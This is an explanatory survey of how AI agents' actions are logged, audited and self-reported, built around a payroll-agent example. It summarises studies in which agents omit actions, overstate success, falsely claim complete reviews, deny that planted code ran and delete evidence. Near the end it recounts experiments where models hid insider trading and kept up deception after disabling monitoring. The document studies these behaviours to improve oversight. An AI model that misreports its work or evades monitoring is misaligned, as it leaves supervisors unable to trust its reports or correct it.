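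Winograd (1974), in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, warned that a sensible answer proves little because it may come from a special-purpose trick. He describes ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation of a psychiatrist, which asked to hear more about the user's family if a sentence contained the word "mother", even if the sentence was about a prince's mother. ELIZA's replies can look as thoughtful as SHRDLU's, and readers need to know how each program works to see why only SHRDLU's reasons should be believed.

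### Agents that store beliefs and plans

*Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Pat Langley and colleagues, 2017) named the general ability *explainable agency* and listed what it requires. An agent with this ability can explain the decisions it made while planning, including why it preferred one option to another. It can report what it did at the level of detail the question calls for, explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted, and put all this in terms people understand. To do all of this, an agent has to remember how it made its decisions as well as what it did. SHRDLU could report its actions and their purposes in ordinary English, but it could say little about the options it had rejected.

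Louise Dennis and Nir Oren (2022), in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, worked on agents that do store much of this. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. Such an agent has a set of beliefs and a library of plans, and selects a plan whose conditions match its beliefs. Dennis and Oren observe that the person asking "why" often has their own idea of what happened, so in their system the person and the agent each have a version of the events, beliefs and plans that led to the act. They take turns revealing parts of their versions until they find where the two diverge or conclude that they agree.

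Suppose the payroll agent were of this kind, and its plan allowed it to use the payroll file whenever the staff directory was offline. The payroll manager is sure the directory was working. After a few exchanges, she finds that she and the agent agree about the plan but not about the directory, which the agent believed was offline because of an error message at 2 a.m. She now knows to investigate the error message rather than the plan. A single long explanation might have included the same fact, but she would have had to pick it out herself.

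Investigators may be unable to question a robot after an accident because it is wrecked or cannot talk. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states. Human investigators would use the recording to find out what happened and why. This is close to Bryson's view of logs as account books for an auditor, since people work out the explanation from the robot's records. But a recording of internal states explains a decision only if somebody can interpret those states. An engineer can understand "obstacle detected, plan 4 selected", but the numbers inside a language model are much harder to interpret.

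### When a language model replaces the plan

An agent built on a language model can have a plan too, but the plan is text. The model may write "use the staff directory, then check for gaps" and follow it for an hour. If it then requests the payroll file, the harness will normally fetch it, because the harness doesn't compare requests with the plan. SHRDLU's arm could move only when a goal required it. By contrast, a language model can make tool calls that don't serve its stated goals, so researchers need experiments to tell how often its stated reasons are the real ones.

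*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) gives an example of how the reason for an action can be lost. In two runs, an agent investigates the same database failure and checks the "listener", the program that accepts connections to the database. In one run it does so because it is working through the system layer by layer, and in the other because it has noticed a telltale code in the error message. The tool calls and results are identical, so nobody can tell from them which reason the agent had. The model's text might contain the reason, but the model may never have stated one, or it may have made up a plausible one afterwards.

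### Reasons recorded during the run

Vispute and Kadam, who work at Oracle, conclude that an agent should write down its reasons as it works, in labelled fields that software can search. They call this record an *Agent Execution Record* and illustrate it with an agent that receives a ticket about failed database connections.

The record opens with the ticket, the versions of the agent and its instructions, and a chain of authority. In the example, this chain runs from an automatic alert and the team responsible for the payments database to the agent, which has permission to read monitoring data. The record also lists the documentation passages that entered the agent's context window, not just those it could have looked up. The agent then writes a plan to check name lookup, the listeners, the network and recent changes.

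For each step, the agent records an *intent* (why it is taking the step), the tool call and its result, an *observation* (what it concludes from the result) and an *inference* (what this means for the investigation). The name lookup works, so the agent checks the listeners next and finds that one machine has none running. It writes a new plan, with a reference to the step that prompted the change, and two steps later concludes that the machine ran out of memory. Its verdict cites the supporting steps and the explanations it rejected.

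The agent supplies almost all of this, including the list of its own tool calls, so Vispute and Kadam add three recorders outside its control. A wrapper around each tool logs every request and response, a trap logs every shell command before it runs, and a background program watches for files that the agent creates, changes or deletes. The agent can read these logs but not alter them. After the session, a program called the reconciler compares them with the agent's record to find missing calls, invented calls and calls with different inputs. It can catch an agent that reports searching the Montreal region when it searched Ashburn.

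| Field | Who writes it | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket, versions, chain of authority | The agent's side, at the start | Nothing in the reconciler |
| Plans and revisions | The agent | Nothing in the reconciler |
| Intent | The agent | Whether a matching tool call followed |
| Tool calls and results | The agent | The outside recorders |
| Observation and inference | The agent | Human review |
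| Verdict and confidence | The agent | Expert judgement of the same case |
| Fidelity score | The reconciler | The logs it worked from |

The database example shows that the reconciler can miss an unsupported conclusion. The name lookup returned three addresses. The agent recorded that all three were "responding" and ruled out a network fault because every machine was reachable, citing the lookup as evidence. But a name lookup only returns addresses and does not contact the machines behind them. The original plan included a separate network check, which is not among the four steps the agent took. The agent's conclusion may still have been right, but the lookup doesn't establish it. The agent's fidelity score would not suffer, because it reported the tool call correctly.

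The recorders could also miss the agent reading the payroll file. The background program watches for changes to files, so it would not record a read. The other recorders would record a wrapped tool or a shell command that opened the file, but if a script opened it, they might again record only the script's name.

Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that the reasons are self-reported and that the agent might write plausible but empty ones. They defend the reasons by comparing them to doctors' case notes and judges' written opinions, which are also self-reported but still useful for audit. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a doctor, unlike the agent, can lose a career for falsifying notes. A better defence is that a recorded reason can later be checked against what the agent did. If the agent writes that it is checking the directory and then never opens it, software can flag the mismatch.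 This works best if the agent records its intent before it sees the result. The published format puts the intent, the result and the conclusion in one entry, so a careful engineer would save the intent separately before the call.

The design also allows *mock replay*, in which the software runs a different model or set of instructions on the recorded tool results and compares the new conclusions with the original ones. Vispute and Kadam intend this for testing upgrades, but an investigator could also use it to test a stated reason, by removing the telltale code from the error message and seeing whether the agent still checks the listener. Vispute and Kadam have described how they would evaluate the design but have not yet reported results, so nobody knows how accurate its reason fields are.

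### Histories that reveal tampering

A record is of little use to the payroll manager if someone can secretly change it before she reads it. The standard protection is a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly change the text without changing the fingerprint. In a *hash chain*, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the fingerprint of the entry before it.

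A toy version can be worked by hand. Each letter is worth its place in the alphabet (a = 1, b = 2 and so on). To get an entry's fingerprint, we add up its letters, add three times the previous fingerprint, and keep the last three digits of the total. The first entry has no previous fingerprint, so we use 0.

| Entry | Text | Sum of letters | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
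| 1 | list folder | 120 | 0 | 120 + 0 | 120 |
| 2 | open payroll | 149 | 120 | 149 + 360 = 509 | 509 |
| 3 | send report | 134 | 509 | 134 + 1,527 = 1,661 | 661 |

Suppose someone changes the second entry to "open directory". The letters add up to 167, so the fingerprint should be 167 + 360 = 527, but the log still has 509. If the forger corrects that number, the third entry no longer fits, because it gives the previous fingerprint as 509. To hide the change, the forger also has to recompute the third entry, which gives 134 + 1,581 = 1,715, or 715. The chain is consistent again but now ends in 715. If the payroll manager received the number 661 by email when the session ended, she can tell that somebody has rewritten the history. If nobody outside kept the final fingerprint, the change goes undetected.

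The toy function would be useless in practice because rearranging the letters of an entry leaves its sum unchanged. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, and for long logs many of them replace the chain with a *Merkle tree*. The program hashes the entries, then hashes the fingerprints together in pairs until a single root fingerprint remains. To check one entry, a person needs only the neighbouring fingerprint at each level, whereas checking a chain takes work in proportion to its length. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a system of this kind for agents on personal computers. With 10,000 entries, a check takes 14 fingerprints, or 448 bytes.

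In PunkGo, only a small trusted program called the kernel can add to the log. The agent submits an action's type (observe, create, mutate or execute), target and details. The kernel checks that the agent has permission and enough budget left, and that the submission is correctly formatted. It then deducts the amount the action requires from the budget, adds the entry and returns a receipt. For actions that a person has marked as sensitive, the kernel logs a request and waits for approval. If the person refuses, the agent still loses a fifth of the amount the action would have used, which discourages it from testing the limits with repeated requests. Most of this takes about a thousandth of a second per action, not counting the person's decision.

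Zhang tested the tamper protection by recording five actions and then changing the third directly in the database. The new fingerprint did not match the stored one, so verification correctly failed.

The kernel writes the sequence number, the fingerprints and the receipt, while the agent reports the details itself. The agent runs programs outside the kernel, then submits the exit code and references to the input and output. The kernel checks that these have the right form but not that they are true. Zhang acknowledges this and says the log's value lies in establishing who claimed what, when and under what authorisation.

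### What the chain leaves out

A hash chain protects only the entries recorded in it, so it cannot reveal an action that was never logged. Suppose the agent opened the payroll file without logging it. The toy log would then contain only "list folder", with the fingerprint 120, and "send report", with the fingerprint 134 + 360 = 494. Both fingerprints would be correct, so the payroll manager would find nothing wrong, even if she had received 494 by email that night.

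Zhang describes the "right to history" in the paper's title as a complete record of every action, but argues formally for something narrower. The kernel records every action the agent submits that is within its permissions and budget, and leaves refused actions out of the log. In one test, Zhang submitted 20 actions, five of them outside the agent's permissions, and the log correctly contained only the other 15. The missing five may be the most interesting for accountability. Zhang calls the omission a deliberate trade-off and mentions an option to log refusals, which an employer would be wise to turn on.

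The problem in the payroll case is more basic, since the agent might have bypassed the kernel. Opening a file counts as observing, which Zhang's tests exempt from the permission check, so the kernel would have logged the action if the agent had submitted it. But the kernel does not confine the agent, so an agent with another route to the folder could read the file without submitting anything. To get a complete log, engineers have to make the recorder the only way to reach the tools and files, or compare its log with the file server's.

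PunkGo also doesn't protect against someone with full control of the computer, who can stop the kernel and rebuild the whole log. On a personal computer, that person is usually the owner. The log can therefore protect the owner against a misbehaving agent, but anyone else the agent harms has to trust the owner. Zhang leaves a defence against this to future work. It would involve running the kernel in a protected area of the processor that even the owner can't tamper with, letting outsiders verify that it runs there, and publishing the root fingerprint somewhere the owner doesn't control.

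A chain can't prove why the agent acted, either. If the agent added "because the directory was out of date" to its entry, the fingerprint would cover those words too. The payroll manager would then know that the agent gave this reason on the night, rather than coming up with it the next morning, but she would have no proof that it was the real reason.

### Explanations rebuilt from traces

Even a complete and unaltered log may run to hundreds of pages. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for turning an execution trace, the log of a finished run, into an explanation that ordinary users can read. The method starts from the log, so it needs no cooperation from the agent.

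Software first puts the trace into a standard form that separates what the agent wrote, such as its reflections and requests to tools, from what came back from its environment. It also splits the user's goal into small requirements, such as "report the headcount for sales" for the payroll agent. At each step, a language model proposes whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled, and what evidence the trace contains. Every proposal must point to a specific item in the trace. Ordinary code then discards proposals that don't point to suitable items and labels the rest by fixed rules. If the agent acts as though the sales headcount is settled but nothing in the trace supports this, the label is "ungrounded". If a tool returned the headcount and the agent kept searching, the label is "missed external evidence". Finally, a language model writes the explanation from the resulting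 report, without consulting the raw trace.

The explained agent writes none of the labels, but its words can affect them. If the only evidence for a requirement is the agent's own reflection, the label is "self grounded", which the method counts as agreement between behaviour and evidence. That may be reasonable for a general-knowledge question, but an investigator would want to treat a "self grounded" case as an unsupported claim.

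Vineis and colleagues tried the method on 548 traces of agents answering questions with tools such as web search. For 32 of these, a human annotator built a reference report directly from the trace. The method's reports matched the reference on about 82 per cent of the items, counting any discrepancy as an error. When the same language model filled in the report without the method, it matched on 6 per cent, and about three-quarters of its reports scored zero. The method did worst, at 64 per cent, on a set of traces that contained mainly the agent's reasoning and no explicit calls to outside tools. This could be due to the agent that produced them, but it is also consistent with actions being easier to identify than thoughts.

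The results for prose explanations are more worrying for anyone who just pastes a log into a chatbot. People judged 46 per cent of the explanations that a model wrote directly from the trace to be unfaithful to it, even though they found 73 per cent reasonably complete. Among the direct explanations rated by both a human and a separate language model, the model gave a good overall mark to 83 per cent and the human to 22 per cent. The human sample covered only 12 questions, but the difference is large.

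The method can explain only what somebody logged. It also takes its requirements from the user's goal, at least in the version Vineis and colleagues tested. The manager who asked for a headcount didn't tell the agent to stay out of the payroll file. Unless someone enters that rule as a requirement, the report could show that every number is well supported by evidence without mentioning that the agent wasn't allowed to use the file.

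### Are logs enough?

An engineer might conclude from these designs that the reason fields are a waste of effort. The harness can log every tool call, the file server can confirm the call, and a hash chain can protect the log. The agent's reasons add only prose of unknown accuracy, which may mislead people who would otherwise rely on the facts. Field studies that compare agents' reports with their logs give this worry some support.

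The engineer is right about the question "did you open the payroll file?", and the payroll manager should not need the agent's word for it. But she also needs to know on whose authority the agent acted, and a log of acts doesn't record that. The entry "open payroll" looks the same whether the head of finance approved it that afternoon or nobody did. Zhang makes a similar complaint about the audit logs of operating systems, which record that a program opened a file but not which agent was acting, or under whose authorisation. A log of acts also leaves out the agent's reason, as the two runs of the database agent illustrate. The manager needs that too, since an agent that opened the file because its name matched a search needs a different repair from one that followed an instruction hidden in a document.

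These two gaps need different remedies. The access-control system already records who granted each permission, so the harness can document the agent's authority by copying that record into the log next to each action, along with any human approval. The agent should not fill in this field itself, because if it misunderstood its permissions, it would record the misunderstanding as fact.

Nobody can copy a language model's reason from another system in this way, because no other system has it. The agent's statement is the natural place to start, as long as the record labels it as a claim and shows when the agent made it. Otherwise, investigators would have to guess which of many possible causes to test. The payroll manager's colleagues, for example, can use the statement to choose a test, rerunning the night's work with an up-to-date staff directory to see whether the agent still opens the payroll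 file.

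## Field studies of agents' reports on their own work

Most people who supervise agents have nothing like a hash chain, and they seldom read their logs closely. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and those who looked at its action log or reasoning mostly skimmed it. They preferred to review the finished work, and several treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done.

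For such users, the narrated history is a large part of the account they get. Researchers have compared these histories with logs mainly in coding, because some developers publish whole sessions, including the agent's messages and tool calls. One collection, SWE-chat, supplied all or part of the data for three of the studies below, so their findings overlap. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, 2026) looked for a similar collection from other kinds of work. One candidate recorded every action and its screen coordinates but nothing the agent had written.

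### Four claims for 59 actions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treated the agent's last message in each SWE-chat session as its report and the recorded tool calls as the log. They could compare the two in 5,115 sessions. About 83 per cent of the collection comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

A language model first split each report into claims, such as "I edited the login page". If a claim named a file or a command, a simple program matched it to the first log entry containing that name. If the agent claimed *not* to have done something, such as changing the settings, the program counted the claim as supported when no log entry involved the settings. These rules settled about 45 per cent of the claims, and a language model judged nearly all the others. The omission rate is the share of logged actions that no claim matched.

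The mean omission rate was 0.906, so reports mentioned about one action in eleven on average. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims.

Most of the high omission rate results from the reports being much shorter than the logs. Each claim could match only one action, so a report that said "I updated all twelve test files" would get credit for a single edit. In a session with 59 actions and four claims, the omission rate can't fall below 55/59, or 0.93, no matter how honest the agent is. To reach zero, the report would need 59 claims, and as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out, it would then be as long as the log. They also say that their data do not show intent. Any summary can be expected to have a high omission rate, probably including one written by a scrupulous human contractor.

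The same caution applies to their second measure. They gave a model only the report and asked it to list, by type, the actions the report implied. They then scored the list against the log from 0 to 1, and the mean score was 0.20. But a list of four actions, all correct, would score only about 0.13 against a log of 59 actions, because the score also drops for actions missing from the list.

Omission is also a weak sign that the developer will later change or remove the agent's code. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where this happened.

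In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined which facts are missing from agents' reports, using 37 set programming tasks rather than work in the field. They wrote 4,799 questions about the state of the work, such as which attempts had failed and what risks remained. A model that read only the agents' reports answered 52 per cent correctly, against 93 per cent for a model that read the full record. The agents themselves did about as well as the second model when asked directly. The gap between the two models was nearly as large for questions that two models had independently labelled relevant to a supervisor's decisions.

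In one of these tasks, an agent repairing Django, a widely used web framework, noticed that a password change could cause a server error for some users instead of logging them out, but it left this out of its progress reports. More often, reports mentioned the matter but gave too little detail for a reader to answer the question. Length explains only part of the loss. When a model with the full record rewrote the reports at about the same total length, readers recovered about eight percentage points more. Models wrote and marked most of the questions, although people checked samples and a second set of models found a similar gap.

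### Reports that lean towards the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured how far agents departed from their plans, which is a separate matter from omission. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six action types, including reading, writing and running a command. For the payroll agent, the sequences might look like this:

| Record | First step | Second step | Third step |
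|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | read (staff directory) | run (a count) | write (report) |
| Log | read (folder listing) | read (payroll file) | write (report) |
| Agent's report | read (staff directory) | run (a count) | write (report) |

Two of the three planned steps, "read" and "write", occur in the log in the planned order, so the departure from the plan is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. All three steps in the agent's report match the plan, but only two match the log. The "repair index" is therefore 3/3 − 2/3, or 0.33. A positive index means that the report is closer to the plan than to what happened.

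In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, the average departure from the plan was 0.36, and agents never carried out about 28 per cent of the steps they had planned. Departing from the plan did not predict whether developers later changed the code, so it was not a sign of bad work. The median repair index was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index rose with the departure (correlation 0.55), and where agents had strayed furthest, their reports tended to describe the abandoned plan.

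Part of this rise is built into the measure, because the index can be positive only when the agent departed from the plan. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan is also shared with the log. That constraint doesn't explain why the typical report leaned towards the plan when the departure was large, so the tendency is probably real, but weaker than the correlation suggests.

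The six types also don't show which file an agent opened, which is what the payroll manager most wants to know. Opening the payroll file and opening the staff directory both count as "read", so an agent that swapped one for the other would seem to have followed its plan exactly. If reports do drift towards plans, the developers who treat the plan as a record of the work may find that the plan and the report agree when neither matches the log.

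### Claims that the records do not support

A report can omit nearly everything and still be true, so measuring how often reports are false requires judging each claim. This has proved harder than counting omissions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to judge claims, and it rated 35 per cent of them unsupported. When they checked 99 of its verdicts by hand, they found that the model had accepted 67 per cent of the claims and the human only 36 per cent, so they drew no conclusion from the 35 per cent figure. One of the claims was "All tests pass", from an agent that had searched the text of the test files but never run a test.

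*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A language model found and labelled the episodes, and human reviewers judged 93 per cent of a sample to be genuine. Of the 16,118 episodes, 22.58 per cent involved inaccurate self-reporting, typically an agent announcing success too early. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38 per cent) and misreading the request (27 per cent) were more common.

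The figure of 22.58 per cent is a share of episodes, not of sessions or reports. It depends on developers noticing a false report and saying so in the chat, so it excludes cases where they fixed the problem without mentioning it or never found it.

In over a quarter of the self-reporting episodes, the agent had also broken a developer's instruction, and it reported that a condition was met when it was not. In the payroll example, this would be a summary falsely saying that the agent had used only permitted files. The share of episodes with inaccurate self-reports grew over time, even as episodes of all kinds became rarer. This growth may partly reflect a change in how people use agents, because such reports are more common in command-line sessions, which made up more of the later data. The growth was not statistically significant within either command-line or editor sessions.

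Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, began with 1,221 of the self-reporting cases that Tang and colleagues had labelled. They kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then conceded that it was wrong or unsupported. A concession proves little by itself, since a model may give way to a user who is mistaken, so the researchers compared each claim with the session's records. They were able to classify 339 claims:

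| Type of false or unsupported claim | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence without ruling out the others |
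| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a new version "deployed and healthy" because of a health check on the old one |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some claims belong to two types.

These reports often described work the agents had actually done. The agent that said "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but the changes never reached the place where the user wanted them. Such claims are hard to catch because a reader who checks the tests will find that they passed.

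To estimate how common unfaithful reports are, Yang and colleagues separately sampled SWE-chat sessions at random and checked 435 reports against the records. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37 per cent) and three or more in 57. They counted claims as unfaithful if they were false or went further than the evidence, so some of these claims may have been true. The researchers warn that the figure describes their sample, not the whole collection. It is still probably the best available estimate for routine reports, because it doesn't depend on users complaining.

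The to-do list shows how a false claim typically came to light. The user saw the total and asked how six pending items had become 14. The agent checked the folder, found the original six items and the four it had added, and changed the total in a status file to ten. Without the question, the wrong total would have stayed there for later sessions to read. In cases like this, dealing with the problem took a median of three more messages from the user and under six minutes of recorded agent time. Some cases took much longer, which raised the means to 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40 per cent of their messages in these cases, compared with 18 per cent in other sessions, although broken software may explain some of the difference.

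Agents seldom corrected themselves before anyone objected. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9 per cent of their episodes, which covered all types of problem. In 91 per cent of these resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 3 per cent it did so unprompted. In Bovens's terms, agents often failed at the informing stage, and questioning corrected this when somebody had a reason to ask.

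Software can do some of this questioning if it has the log. Yang and colleagues built a detector that gives GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, the report, the record that precedes it and their list of typical errors. The detector caught 87 per cent of the claims that human annotators had marked as unfaithful, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were ones the annotators had marked. The same model caught 60 per cent when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. However, the test reports came from the same collection as the list of errors, so the detector might do worse on reports from an office agent.

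### A companion that seemed to remember

A developer can restart the server and see whether the error is gone, but users have much less chance of checking what an agent says about its inner workings. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, studied this with Lita, a companion agent they built for the workplace chat service Slack. Nine colleagues in Japan talked with it for about 32 days.

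Lita had three layers of long-term memory: facts about each user, patterns in each user's behaviour, and Lita's first-person notes on how it was changing. In the last two layers, the program was meant to merge each new entry with any similar old one and raise the confidence assigned to the result. To compare entries, it split them at the spaces and looked for at least three words in common. But the entries were in Japanese, which isn't normally written with spaces between words, so each entry counted as one long word. No two entries ever matched, and the program never merged any.

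The confidence scores therefore stayed at their starting value, and the program discarded the oldest entries whenever a store filled up. It lost 73.6 per cent of its observations about users' behaviour, with the heaviest losses for the most talkative users. Lita kept 12 of 61 observations about the person who talked to it most and 10 of 15 about the person who talked to it least.

The users' ratings barely reflected this. On average, they rated Lita's memory of earlier conversations at 67 per cent of the scale and its understanding of their interests at 50 per cent. The memory rating had some basis, since the layer for facts worked and lost nothing, but the rating for understanding concerned the layer that was discarding most of its material. Users were more sceptical that Lita felt itself changing through its conversations, and only one of the nine agreed with that statement.

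Ikeda and Ishikawa explain this by saying that users can judge claims about an agent's visible behaviour or their own relationship with it, but not claims about its internal workings. Users notice when Lita recalls something, but not when it discards an observation. This is only an interpretation. The users had little contact with Lita, and the anonymous ratings can't be linked to individual logs.

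Nobody had meant to deceive the users. Ikeda and Ishikawa discovered the fault themselves, but only about four months after the trial, when they audited the program and its records. Their procedure marks each statement an agent makes about itself as supported, contradicted or unresolved. It would suit the payroll case well. The file server's log could support or contradict "I used only the staff directory", but "I believed the directory was out of date" might have to stay unresolved.

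### Using a history that the agent selected

An agent's account of its work is still worth reading, because a log is a poor place to start. In one of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants saw a long list of an agent's steps with summaries in between, and they missed small but important errors. The payroll manager can at least learn from four sentences by the agent what the job was and which parts the agent presented as finished.

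She can also use the history to decide where to look. If a claim names a file or command, she can go straight to the log entry for it, as the matching program did. If a claim is about an outcome, such as "the headcount is correct", she should look for the step that established it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that about a third of the claims they extracted were about outcomes, and they suggest that software should flag any that have no verifying action in the log.

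The history is much less useful for judging what it leaves out, because the agent being questioned chose what to include. Suppose the payroll manager thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent opened the file, and the summary doesn't mention it. If the agent opened the file and mentions one action in ten, there was a 90 per cent chance that the summary would not mention it. If the agent never opened the file, the summary would almost certainly not mention it. The omission should therefore lower her estimate only from 50 per cent to 0.9/1.9, or about 47 per cent. Because the agent routinely leaves out most of its actions, a damaging omission looks normal, whether or not anything in the model favoured it.

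She can reduce this problem by choosing the topics herself. When Xu and colleagues had a model add an ordinary summary to the existing reports, readers recovered only 3 per cent of the facts they could not otherwise infer. When the instructions named the categories to cover, readers recovered 60 per cent, but the summaries were more than three times as long. When the instructions named the categories but the summaries were kept close to ordinary length, readers recovered 11 per cent. The company could require every overnight summary to list the files the agent opened outside the staff directory. It would be safer still if the harness filled in that list from the log and the agent only explained the entries.

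## Experiments on what agents say they did

In the field studies, researchers had to work out afterwards what each agent had done and which parts of it mattered. In an experiment, they can set the task, plant something in it that a good report should mention, and record every action. They can then compare the agent's report with what they know happened. This works for claims about what an agent did, but claims about its reasons need other experiments.

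### Reviews of files that the agent never opened

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents the long and rather tedious job of reviewing a folder of files and writing a one-page brief. The five folders ranged from 100 files of code for a billing service to several hundred documents from a software team's backlog. The tools worked, and the files fitted into the context window of every commercial model in the test, so those agents could have finished the job. Each agent also had to explain how it had scoped its review, and nothing in the instructions encouraged cheating.

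Smyth and colleagues say that an agent *overclaims* when it asserts in its final response an action or a level of completion that the evidence in its own context contradicts. An agent that claims to have read a file it never opened is overclaiming, even if it did not mean to deceive anyone and its conclusions are right. Leaving work unfinished does not count as overclaiming if the agent admits it.

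To find out what each agent had read, software first identified the lines in each file that appeared in no other file. It counted a file as "touched" if at least one of those lines appeared in a tool result. This standard is generous, because an agent could touch a thousand-line file by seeing one of its lines in a search. If the agent had missed any files, a language model received the agent's final response and a list of touched and untouched files, then judged whether the response disclosed the gap, omitted it or denied it.

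The experiment covered 12 models and five jobs. Each model did every job 20 times, except for one that refused three of the jobs on security grounds, which left 1,140 runs.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | – |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 19.6% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 27.5% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |

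Agents missed at least one file in 68 per cent of runs, and 80 per cent of the reviews from those runs misled the reader, either by what they claimed or by what they left out. Across models, the rate ranged from 59 per cent (Claude Opus 5) to 96 per cent (OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna).

Models misled their readers in different ways. When Claude Opus 5 missed files, it always wrote something about its coverage, admitting the gap in 25 runs and falsely claiming a complete review in 36. xAI's Grok-4.6 made only eight false claims but did not mention the gap in 54 runs. A false claim probably does more damage than an omission to a reader who trusts it, but it is easier to refute, because one untouched file disproves it. If the agent wrote nothing about coverage, there is no false sentence to refute.

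The false claims hid missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four defects in each folder, such as a fraud alarm that did nothing when it went off. Agents that touched every file missed 32 per cent of the defects, while those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 77 per cent, but their readers knew that somebody had to look again.

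The 27.5 per cent of incomplete reviews that left out the gap may be partly excusable, because a sensible reviewer with one page to fill would search for likely problems instead of opening every file, and might see no need to say so. But the instructions did ask about scope, and this reasoning does not excuse the 52.8 per cent that claimed a complete review. The choice of jobs is a bigger limitation. Smyth and colleagues made the folders large and spread the evidence across them partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce overclaiming. They warn against applying the rates to all agentic work, and an agent that only has to count staff in a single directory would presumably do better.

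They also tested whether delegation helps. In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, they either required or forbade the use of subagents, which are further agents that take on parts of the job. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 87 to 97 per cent. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader also rose, from 81 to 94 per cent, but far fewer reviews were incomplete, so misleading reports fell from about 46 to about 30 per cent of all runs.

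Even a perfect log cannot settle whether some claims about conduct are true. In a side experiment, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a mathematical proof with a faulty step and asked it to sign off on the proof. In some runs the model approved it and restated the faulty step in corrected form, without mentioning the change. It also claimed that every step had a justification and that it had checked the argument line by line, although the faulty step was the only one with no justification. The model had read the file, so a log of its tool calls would be consistent with its report. Smyth and colleagues suggest, only as an interpretation, that the model may have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking this one. Similarly, if the payroll agent claimed to have checked that its headcount left out people who had resigned, the log might show that it had read the relevant dates but not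 whether it had used them.

### Reports after something went wrong

The payroll manager worries that her agent did something and left it out of its account, which is the opposite of overclaiming, where an agent reports work it did not do. The closest experiment to her case is in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* by Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026). They gave agents an ordinary data-processing task in a folder where they had planted untrusted code. The code was harmless and only left a marker file when it ran. A monitor outside the agents' environment recorded every change to the files.

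The planted code ran in 62 of the 90 trials, which covered 15 models. The agent's final report mentioned the security issue in only 13 of those 62 trials. In 46 of the 62, the agent had written something during the work that showed awareness of the risk, so agents had shown awareness in at least 33 of the 49 trials where the report left the issue out.

Three of the 13 reports that mentioned the issue denied that the code had run. The independent record showed that it had run twice in one of these trials, six times in another and 19 times in the third. In the third trial, an agent built on the model GLM-5.3 claimed that the planted file had never run. A reviewer who only checked whether reports mentioned the issue would have counted all three as disclosures.

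These denials were not necessarily lies, because the code ran as a side effect of other commands and an agent could have missed it. The payroll agent could make the same mistake if it wrote a script that searched every file in the shared folder, then sincerely reported that it had never opened the payroll file. The manager would still be basing her decisions on a false statement. A careful agent would say only that it had not deliberately opened the file, or would check before claiming more.

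The folder was no more reliable as evidence of whether the code had run. Agents deleted the marker in six of the 62 trials and overwrote it in four, so anyone who looked for it afterwards would have concluded that the code had not run. In another trial, the code never ran, but an agent happened to save its own work where the marker would have been.

Each model had only six trials, all with the same harness, so the study provides little evidence about how models differ. The task was also a one-sentence request about data, so an agent might reasonably have thought its report should be about the data. A direct question would have removed that excuse, but Yang, Lu and colleagues did not ask one.

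Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) found in *The Agent Knew* that showing agents the true log before they wrote their reports reduced one type of false report only slightly.

### Denials under questioning

The best-known early experiment in which an agent was questioned about its actions is a 2023 simulation of insider trading by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. GPT-4 played a stock trader at a company whose management disapproved of insider trading. It received a tip about a merger, traded on it, and gave its manager a different reason for the trade. When the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger in advance, it often said it had not.

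In 2024 Apollo Research questioned models after they had done something deceptive in a test, such as switching off a monitoring mechanism. OpenAI's o1 kept up the deception in more than 85 per cent of its answers to follow-up questions.

These experiments showed that a model can keep up a false story under questioning. They are a poor guide to how often an ordinary office agent would do so because, as Smyth and colleagues point out, studies of this type give the model a goal to protect or a misdeed to conceal. The models tested are also old now.

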